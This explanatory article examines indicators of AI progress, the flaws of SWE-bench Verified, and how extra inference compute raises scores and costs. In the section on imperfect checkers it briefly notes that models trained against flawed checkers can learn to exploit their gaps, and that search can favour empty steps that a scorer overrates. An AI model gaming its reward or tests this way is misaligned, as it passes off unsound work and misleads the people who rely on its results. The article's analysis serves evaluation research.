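# Indicators of where AI capabilities are heading, from inference compute to effects on software work

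## What an indicator of AI progress is and how to judge one

An indicator of AI progress is a measurable quantity that people take as evidence of how capable AI is or soon will be. Test scores are a familiar example. Others include the computing power companies buy, the length of the jobs AI systems finish unaided, the speed of programmers who use AI, the revenue of firms that sell it, and the share of AI research that AI does. Governments, investors and safety researchers rely on these indicators because nobody can observe what AI will be able to do in a year or two, or what harm could follow. All of these indicators can mislead, for different reasons.

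### Terms

The system being tested is usually a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. Developers use large amounts of data to adjust these settings automatically. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. Training compute is the number of computing operations used to make a model. Inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards, whether to answer users or to produce material for further training.

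A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more inference compute per question. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal. A harness (many authors write "scaffold") is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages its memory and decides how many attempts it gets. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

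Many of these quantities grow exponentially, so analysts describe them by how long they take to double, called the doubling time. Getting from a starting value A to a value B takes the doubling time multiplied by log₂(B/A). If AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour, for example, reaching 16-hour tasks requires four doublings (2, 4, 8, 16). These take 16 months if the doubling time is 4 months and 28 months if it is 7, so a three-month difference in the doubling time moves the forecast date by a year.

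### Inputs, capabilities and effects

An indicator of AI progress can track inputs, capabilities or effects. Inputs are the resources that go into AI, chiefly computing power and money. Capabilities are what models can do when tested. Effects are the changes in productivity and jobs that result when people use the models, and the incidents in which AI causes harm or helps someone cause it.

Inputs usually change first, because a company has to pay for a data centre and build it before it can train a model there. Effects mostly come last, because firms must adopt the tools and reorganise work around them, and statisticians must then collect the figures. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest and a lagging one moves after it, so the same indicator can lead one change and lag another. For example, benchmark scores lag spending on chips and lead any change in employment.

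*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) published by the research organisation RAND, gives reasons not to infer one kind of indicator in this ordering from another. (They use artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean roughly AI that performs most economically valuable work at human level or better.) They rate trends in compute and capital investment as highly robust signals, but compute is necessary but not sufficient for capability, and investors can all be wrong together. Robustness in their ratings also means that a signal is consistent and independent, and such a signal may not predict dates accurately. They give forecasts of economic impact their lowest rating because nobody has a validated model of how fast a capability spreads through an economy.

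Flat productivity statistics also do not show that models are weak. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone sells it.

### Five questions, tried on one benchmark

Five questions apply to any indicator. Does it measure what its users claim? How noisy is it? Does it saturate, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart? Who measures it, and what stake do they have in the result? What else could change the number? SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming for about eighteen months, had problems with all five.

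Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers develop software in public. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or a request) with the human-written change that resolved it, in one of 12 projects written in Python. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. The evaluator then runs tests that the agent has not seen, including some that failed on the old code and some that already passed. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass.

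For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, and three people reviewed each task. OpenAI threw out 68.3% of the tasks, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests, and chose 500 for the new version. Its model GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these in August 2024. The best published score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and urged other AI developers to do the same.

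SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of software work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the tasks in under an hour, by the annotators' estimates, and that nearly half of all the tasks came from a single project, the web framework Django. Passing the tests also does not guarantee that a fix is good. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes. Without knowing who or what had written the fixes, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automated tests, some for poor style and some because the fix did not work or broke other code.

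The same experiment gives a rough idea of how noisy the maintainers' verdicts are. METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' verdicts were still about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. METR also found that the gap widened over time, but it calls this weak evidence because the trend disappears when only record-setting models are counted. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on ability, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. Sampling error adds further noise. On 500 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

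OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. Engineers judged 59.4% of them defective. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. That makes about 82 defective tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The best score was 80.9%, and in that sense the benchmark was nearly solved well short of 100%. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had checked 40 hard tasks and put the error rate at only 5–10%, so the error rate people find depends on how thoroughly they check.

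All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks, which means they had been trained on some of the material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue did not, and linked it to a later release of Django. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while exposure in training raised them, and the score alone does not show which effect was larger.

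Judging an indicator also requires knowing who did the measuring. OpenAI helped to build the benchmark, competed on it, and then retired it. METR notes that models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, so OpenAI had a motive to drop it. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed". Other cases look worse. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a result on it. Companies also choose when to publish. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, that companies release their best internal scores on a fixed schedule,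 such as every three months, because a public release may come long after the capability is reached.

A model's score also depends on how it is tested. OpenAI observed in 2024 that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of the benchmark, depending on the harness. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% in its developer's own report, which used a different harness. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limit together, and performance improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Combining scores from before and after the upgrade would make AI progress appear to jump because of the change in testing.

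SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, ran into the same problems faster. Frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the company's recommendation. Some tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete fixes could pass. There is still good evidence that AI programming improved. A rise from 33% to 81% is far too large to be noise, and METR's maintainers also accepted more work from newer models. But the benchmark score was less precise than people took it to be.

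### Why timing matters

An accurate indicator can still come too late for people to prepare. Safeguards such as new safety tests, tighter security or changes in the law take months or years to build. If a safeguard takes 12 months and the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 4 months, that length will have grown eightfold by the time the safeguard works. If it doubles every 7 months, it will have grown a little over threefold. Designers therefore have to plan for the AI systems that will exist when the safeguard is ready.

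Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Sarma and colleagues think the right time to act depends on the field. They argue that security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, before a model is released. Labour policy can wait for observed effects, provided that governments have already built systems for unemployment support and retraining, which takes years. They concede that much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

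Their review synthesizes existing work and contains no new data. Language models drafted most of its text under the direction of RAND researchers, who checked and revised it. The review lists five domains for continuous tracking, and the last column of the table below adds the distinction between inputs, capabilities and effects.

| Domain | What to monitor | What it bears on | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
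| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that resist memorisation | Whether current methods can yield genuine reasoning | Capability |
| R&D automation | Share of AI research and engineering that AI largely performs; its part in new research directions | Whether AI could speed up its own development | Effect, and an input to the next models |
| Economic utility | Productivity by skill level, depth of adoption, national statistics | The gap between what AI can do and what it changes | Effect |
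| Compute investment | Cost of training runs; whether capability still rises with compute | Whether returns are diminishing | Input |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of security evaluations, for example in cyber security and biology | Whether knowledge is turning into operational ability | Capability |

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning once a model crosses them. Sarma and colleagues still want some milestones to trigger a reassessment. For example, if AI completes multi-week software projects on its own, they think planners should revise any assumption that AGI is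 far off. They say little about the drawback of this flexibility, which is that a threshold that commits nobody to anything is easy to explain away when it arrives. The leading AI companies take the opposite approach in their safety frameworks, which tie stricter protocols to specific dangerous capabilities.

### Extending the trend or reasoning from first principles

All this tracking relies on the assumption that present measurements help predict the future. The simplest way to use them is to fit a trend and extend it. This method uses data that others can check and requires no theory of intelligence. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) grants that it is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He objects to using it for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, which he expects to account for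 most of the future economic gains.

Erdil gives good examples of people failing to foresee what AI would be able to do. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be limited to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, leaves out programming, mathematics and question answering. Erdil mainly criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20% of tasks (by wages) that language models could affect, kept the 23% of those that are worth automating, and applied a cost saving of about 15% to the remaining 4.6%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he objects to keeping the list of tasks fixed for a decade.

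Erdil's alternative starts from the brain, which shows that the tasks humans perform are possible with limited resources. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ over the billion seconds of life up to age 30. Frontier models passed that amount of training compute around 2023. Developers can also match the data a human sees on most tasks, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a bound Erdil takes from thermodynamics. He assumes that developers might need any amount of compute between what the field has used so far (up to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵ to find one, with each power of ten equally likely. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because of doubts about the model, but then argues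 that the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training and inference compute.

The answer depends heavily on the range. With the same reasoning, lowering the upper limit to 10⁴⁰ gives 30%, and starting from 10²⁶, the low end of Erdil's estimate of past spending, gives 16%. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that forecasts based on brain comparisons rely on quantities whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that such forecasts may not persuade readers with different starting beliefs. Several of the failures Erdil cites came from assuming that future AI would resemble present AI, which is a different mistake from extending a measured curve.

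Extrapolation is the better tool for forecasting one or two years ahead on tasks that AI already performs in part. Erdil's argument is about horizons beyond a few years, and it matters most for benchmarks on which every model scores near zero. Such scores show no trend to extend, and a straight line through them may put success decades away. Erdil's examples are remote office work and robotics. In early 2025 he saw no good benchmarks for either and expected poor scores on any that appeared. Low scores on such benchmarks would have been weak evidence that success was far off.

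## How more inference compute raises performance

A trained model often gives better answers when it uses more inference compute, the computing done to answer each question. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many separate attempts and have a vote or an automatic checker pick one. A second model can score partial solutions and steer the search. An agent can keep working for hours, alone or alongside copies of itself. Each method works only under certain conditions, which determine how much a score can rise and how useful the gain is outside the test.

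### Longer chains of reasoning

A language model does a limited amount of computing for each token it writes. If it writes out intermediate steps, it does more computing before it commits to an answer, and later steps can build on earlier ones. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord compared training to a person's schooling and inference compute to the time that person gets to do a job. A model that answers at once is like an employee who has to write a client's report in one go. The developer pays for training once, but extra inference compute costs money each time the model does a task.

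A longer chain helps only if the model can notice and repair its own mistakes, which most models could not do in mid-2024. Simply asking models to correct themselves was known to be largely ineffective, so in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on examples in which up to four wrong answers preceded a right one. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the model's accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the fourth. But the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers needed a vote or a scoring model to choose among all the versions.

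Reinforcement learning (RL) offered a more general solution. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward. The model writes many chains of reasoning for each problem, and a program checks each final answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution or running tests on the code. Training then makes the chains that ended correctly more likely. People don't have to write example reasoning or grade individual steps. If chains that include double-checking or starting over succeed more often, the model learns to write more of them. The method requires verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can easily check, and a model that sometimes succeeds at them already.

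OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind. OpenAI said o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose smoothly both with more RL and with more time to think. Because of the extra thinking, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, needed 70 hours to run o1 on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

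The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and a paper describing how RL had produced its reasoning. Later that year, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that developers of all major general-purpose models now used RL to improve reasoning. This training helps explain why the gains were largest where answers are easy to verify, and it makes progress in those fields weaker evidence about work that programs can't check.

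A long chain also takes time, because the model must finish each token before it starts the next. Separate attempts can run in parallel. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 MATH problems. One model either wrote chains of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens or voted among shorter attempts of fixed length. The longer chains used tokens more efficiently, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

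### Repeated attempts

Models choose their tokens partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem may take a different route. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

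1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 5% of solving a problem on each independent try, 14 tries give about a 51% chance of at least one success and 45 tries give 90%. If p is 0.5%, reaching 90% takes about 460 tries, so a problem with one-tenth the chance of success per try needs roughly ten times the compute. If p is zero, no number of tries helps. Unlike repeated tries, a longer chain of reasoning can raise p itself.

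In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub tasks from the same family as SWE-bench Verified. An open model from DeepSeek resolved 15.9% of the issues with one try and 56% with at least one of 250 tries. The best system at the time resolved 43% with a single try. Hidden tests determined which tries succeeded, but a programmer with a new bug doesn't have such tests. On another set of programming problems, the small models of the Pythia family solved nothing even in 10,000 tries.

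Allowing a model more submissions can raise its score, as in an example from OpenAI's 2024 announcement. A version of o1 with further training in programming entered the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. It wrote many more candidates than that and used tests and a scoring model to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field, whereas choosing at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

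Without a checker, the simplest way to choose an answer is to take the most common one. Voting works only when answers can be compared, as numbers can, and the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of attempts are right, a large vote will almost always be right when the errors are scattered, but almost always wrong when 40% of attempts make the same mistake. With 64 attempts per problem, voting raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and a scoring model choosing among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

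Brown and colleagues found that voting can stop improving results long before additional attempts stop solving new problems. They tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 128 MATH problems. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The higher figures probably include some lucky guesses, since many of the answers are short numbers, but the model still produced far more correct answers than these methods picked out.

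### Imperfect checkers and correlated attempts

The formula overestimates the success rate when attempts are correlated or the checker makes mistakes. Attempts by one model often fail together because the model misreads the question the same way each time or lacks a fact it needs. Suppose a model has no chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance per try on the others. Its average is still 5% per try, but it can never solve more than half of the tasks.

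Suppose instead that every task has p = 5%, but the checker passes all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 500 are correct and 475 are wrong but pass. If the user takes the first answer that passes, it is correct only 51% of the time (500 out of 975). More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that the passing answer is correct.

| Tasks solved correctly after | 1 try | 14 tries | 45 tries | 200 tries |
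|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tries, perfect checker | 5% | 51% | 90% | over 99% |
| No chance on half of the tasks, 10% per try on the rest | 5% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Checker also passes 5% of wrong answers | 5% | 39% | 51% | 51% |

Correlated attempts and a faulty checker give almost the same success rates in this example, but the user sees different results when they fail. With correlated attempts and a sound checker, the user learns that no solution was found, whereas with a faulty checker, the user receives a wrong answer marked as correct.

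Repeated tries raise scores more slowly on real benchmarks because the problems vary in difficulty. If the success probabilities of a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k tries is 1/(k + 1), so cutting failures to 1% takes 99 tries. If every problem had a 50% chance of success, seven tries would be enough. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on MATH. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more tries, as expected. Across all the problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell only as a power law, roughly a × k^(−b), because a small group of very hard problems accounted for most of the remaining failures.

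Near a perfect score, halving the remaining failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many tries, where b is the curve's exponent. That is twice as many if b = 1 and about a thousand times as many if b = 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues also showed how to estimate b from the spread of single-try success rates. On artificial data with a known answer, their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute than fitting the curve directly. An evaluator could use it to estimate what a well-funded user would get from many tries without running all of them.

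The best evidence on checkers that make mistakes comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The researchers let models retry short programming tasks until the code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough set. In one task, a program had to keep only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more of these faulty solutions that passed. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong.

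Errors also became more frequent as the number of tries grew, because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where they were more likely to be false. Stroebl and colleagues then set the penalty for a false solution at four times the benefit of a correct one. The best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try at all. Their models and tasks are old and simple by now, and the exact numbers will not carry over, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any checker that passes wrong answers. A formal proof checker avoids this ceiling because it accepts only valid proofs. Stroebl and colleagues add that a faulty checker also harms RL, since a model can learn to exploit the checker's gaps.

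### Search guided by a scoring model

Finishing a solution wastes compute if its first step was wrong. A scoring model can rate partial solutions and drop the bad ones early. In the version called beam search, the language model writes several possible first steps, the scorer keeps the best ones, and the language model writes several continuations of each. This cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The method needs a scorer that can predict whether a partial solution is likely to lead to a correct answer.

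Snell and colleagues trained such a scorer without human marking. They had the model finish the problem many times from each step of a solution, and rated the step by the share of attempts that ended correctly. When the budget was small, beam search guided by this scorer clearly beat picking the best of several complete answers. At larger budgets, up to 256 answers per problem, its advantage shrank, and it often did worse. The search had begun to find solutions that received high scores they didn't deserve, such as ones with repetitive, empty steps or ones only one or two steps long. The most elaborate search method generally did worse than the others at the same budget.

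The effect also depended on problem difficulty. More beam search worsened results on easy problems and improved them on moderately hard ones, while results on the hardest problems hardly changed under any method. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of the simple approach with as little as a quarter of the compute. This somewhat overstates the saving, because it excludes the 2,048 attempts per problem used to sort the problems by difficulty. At equal total compute, a small model with extra inference could beat a model 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of compute.

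### Agents that work for hours

An agent receives new information as it works, such as an error message or a test result. This feedback lets it correct mistakes that it could not find by thinking alone. Long tasks depend on such corrections. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the agent cannot fix errors, the task succeeds only 37% of the time.

The agent also has to remember what it has learned, although a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much forgetting can lower performance. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its scores compare the number of actions an AI needs with a human baseline. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew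 too long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game repeatedly and scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary (compaction), the score rose to 38.3% with one-sixth of the output tokens, which suggests that much of the original compute had gone into rediscovering what the model had already learned.

Agents can also work in parallel. The simplest way is to repeat the whole task, as Brown and colleagues did on SWE-bench Lite, where each of the 250 tries was a complete agent run with its own edits. As with any repetition, something must then identify the run that worked. Dividing one large job among several agents requires fairly independent parts and an agent or a person to fit the results together.

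### Why the curves look straight

Developers usually plot scores against inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal distance to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The results often form a nearly straight line, which means

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute).

Here b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute. If b is 10 points, going from 40% to 50% takes ten times the compute, and going from 40% to 70% takes a thousand times. In Brown and colleagues' test on SWE-bench Lite, 250 times as many attempts added 40 points, or about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 10 points would have taken 1,000 attempts per issue in total.

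Repeated attempts produce a straight line like this when the problems vary widely in difficulty. Ten tries solve most problems with a success rate above one in ten, and a hundred tries solve most of those above one in a hundred. If each tenfold range of success rates contains equally many problems, each tenfold increase in tries solves the same number of additional problems. The line flattens once few unsolved problems are left, so the full curve is shaped like a stretched S. For longer chains of reasoning, the straight line is mainly an observation by developers.

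In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord warns that charts with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis make progress look better than it is. People are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. On these charts, a straight line means that steady gains in score require exponentially more compute. Trying the same thing repeatedly also requires compute to grow this way. Ord guessed that o1 did better than such brute force, but OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis and gave little evidence either way.

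Ord's main example is o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI's published results on the first ARC-AGI benchmark seemed to show a jump from 32% to 88% within months. But o3 at its high setting used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 at its low setting, and no two results had the same cost. A single puzzle cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve it for about $3. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord added that o3 had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for one task. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on puzzles of the same type, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from a better model. Ord wants developers to publish full curves of score against cost, over ranges that overlap between models, with brute force and human performance on the same chart. A steeper curve or a higher ceiling would impress him more than a curve that has only shifted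 left, where the same scores cost less by a constant factor.

Ord is right about how to read the charts, but he undervalues the leftward shift of the curves as models get cheaper to run. If each gain costs ten times more than the last, a model that is ten times cheaper to run delivers one further gain for the old price, and prices have been falling fast. Rising costs are also weak evidence of inefficiency when the tasks are getting longer, since a person would charge more for a longer job too. One very expensive run can be worthwhile if it solves a problem that cheap runs never solve. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord made a broader claim, that gains from exponentially growing inputs cannot last forever and that inference scaling would "soon start running out of steam". It is hard to dispute that the gains must end eventually, but whether they will end soon depends on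 how quickly models become more efficient, which a curve for a single model cannot show.

### One model with two harnesses

Some results do not follow the straight line. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives the model's score and total cost at six reasoning effort settings, each tested with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long records.

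| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, the maximum-effort run scored highest and cost the least. It scored 27.5 points more than the run with no reasoning, at about half the cost. The likely reason is that a model that understands the game sooner wastes fewer moves, and every move uses tokens. An effort setting is therefore a poor substitute for a measured budget. Scores also did not rise steadily with effort, since low effort did much worse than no reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, all the scores are within about three points of each other near the top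 of the scale, too close to show much about the value of extra effort.

The harness affected Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Reported scores such as 99.9% or 62.7% are incomplete without the harness and the cost.

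OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the features its customers get, because these best match real use. ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should cope with the plain interface, which also tests every company's models under the same conditions. Both positions are reasonable, since the adapter result is better evidence of what Astra can do in practice and the Standard result is better for comparing it with other models. ARC Prize now publishes both. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that widely repeated reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like gain was 55 points instead of 92.

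## How much recent progress rests on inference compute, and what it costs

Inference compute costs money on every task. If recent gains came mostly from using more of it, progress may slow when few customers can afford the next increase. Toby Ord expects this slowdown. His critics reply that costs fall quickly, and that new models do work that older ones could not do at any price.

### Ord's split

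RL teaches a reasoning model to give better answers at a given length and to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning. In October 2025, Ord tried to measure these two gains separately in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He used Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, and used the trend to estimate its score with outputs as short as the older model's. He attributed the gap between the two models at that length to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer outputs.

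| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH required chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Two Epoch AI researchers, Ho and Berg, had earlier credited each source with about half of the improvement. They compared the older model with the reasoning model after switching off the latter's thinking, but the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much. Ord's method corrects for this difference. However, his analysis covers only one pair of models, and its straight trend lines cannot hold near 100%, though Ord also found that inference had the larger share when he used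 curved lines.

The shares also depend on the order of counting. Write S(old, short) for the older model's score with short outputs, and so on. Ord splits the total gain into

[S(new, short) − S(old, short)] + [S(new, long) − S(new, short)].

Ord could equally have given the older model the long outputs first. If that model can't use the extra tokens, its score would stay the same, and all 34 points of the gain on MATH would be attributed to training. Ord's order makes sense for a question about cost, because it shows how much of the gain users have to pay for each time they run the model. It does not show that the older model would have done as well with a bigger token budget.

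On hard tasks, more inference compute clearly would not have let older models match newer ones. In METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks that take a skilled person roughly ten minutes, however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 got past two hours. Some forecasters conclude that on the tasks that matter most, no practical amount of inference can make up for a weaker model. The small Pythia models that solved nothing in 10,000 tries are a more extreme case. These results are a good reason not to read Ord's 82% figure as meaning that the models barely improved. But GPT-5 also needs long outputs to complete two-hour tasks, so his point about who pays, and how often, still holds.

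### Why Ord expects a slowdown

Ord thinks growth in pre-training had stalled by late 2024. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers turned instead to reinforcement learning (RL), which used so little compute at first that they could scale RL up 10 or 100 times before doubling the total cost of training. Once RL makes up a large share of that cost, further growth in RL can no longer be as cheap.

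The other way to keep improving performance is to use more inference compute, and the cost of that grows with the number of customers. If an answer costs one cent and each further step in performance takes 30 times as many tokens, the next three steps would raise the cost per answer to 30 cents, then $9, then $270.

Ord also estimated that RL gives poor returns on compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) retraces his calculation, which uses the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from inference would take about four tenfold increases in RL compute instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute. Epoch AI doubts this figure because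 it is based on so few points, and the charts' compute axes have no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

### How long a high cost lasts

Epoch AI's main reply is that a given capability gets cheaper over time. Developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, a method called distillation. They also run models more efficiently and train them to reason more briefly, and new chips make each operation cheaper. To reach 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

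Epoch AI estimates that the cost of achieving a given AI capability generally falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5–10 a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be reversed in about one and a half to two years. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the decline may slow because very small models may never handle long, varied work. It also cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models, which tend to be more brittle on other tasks.

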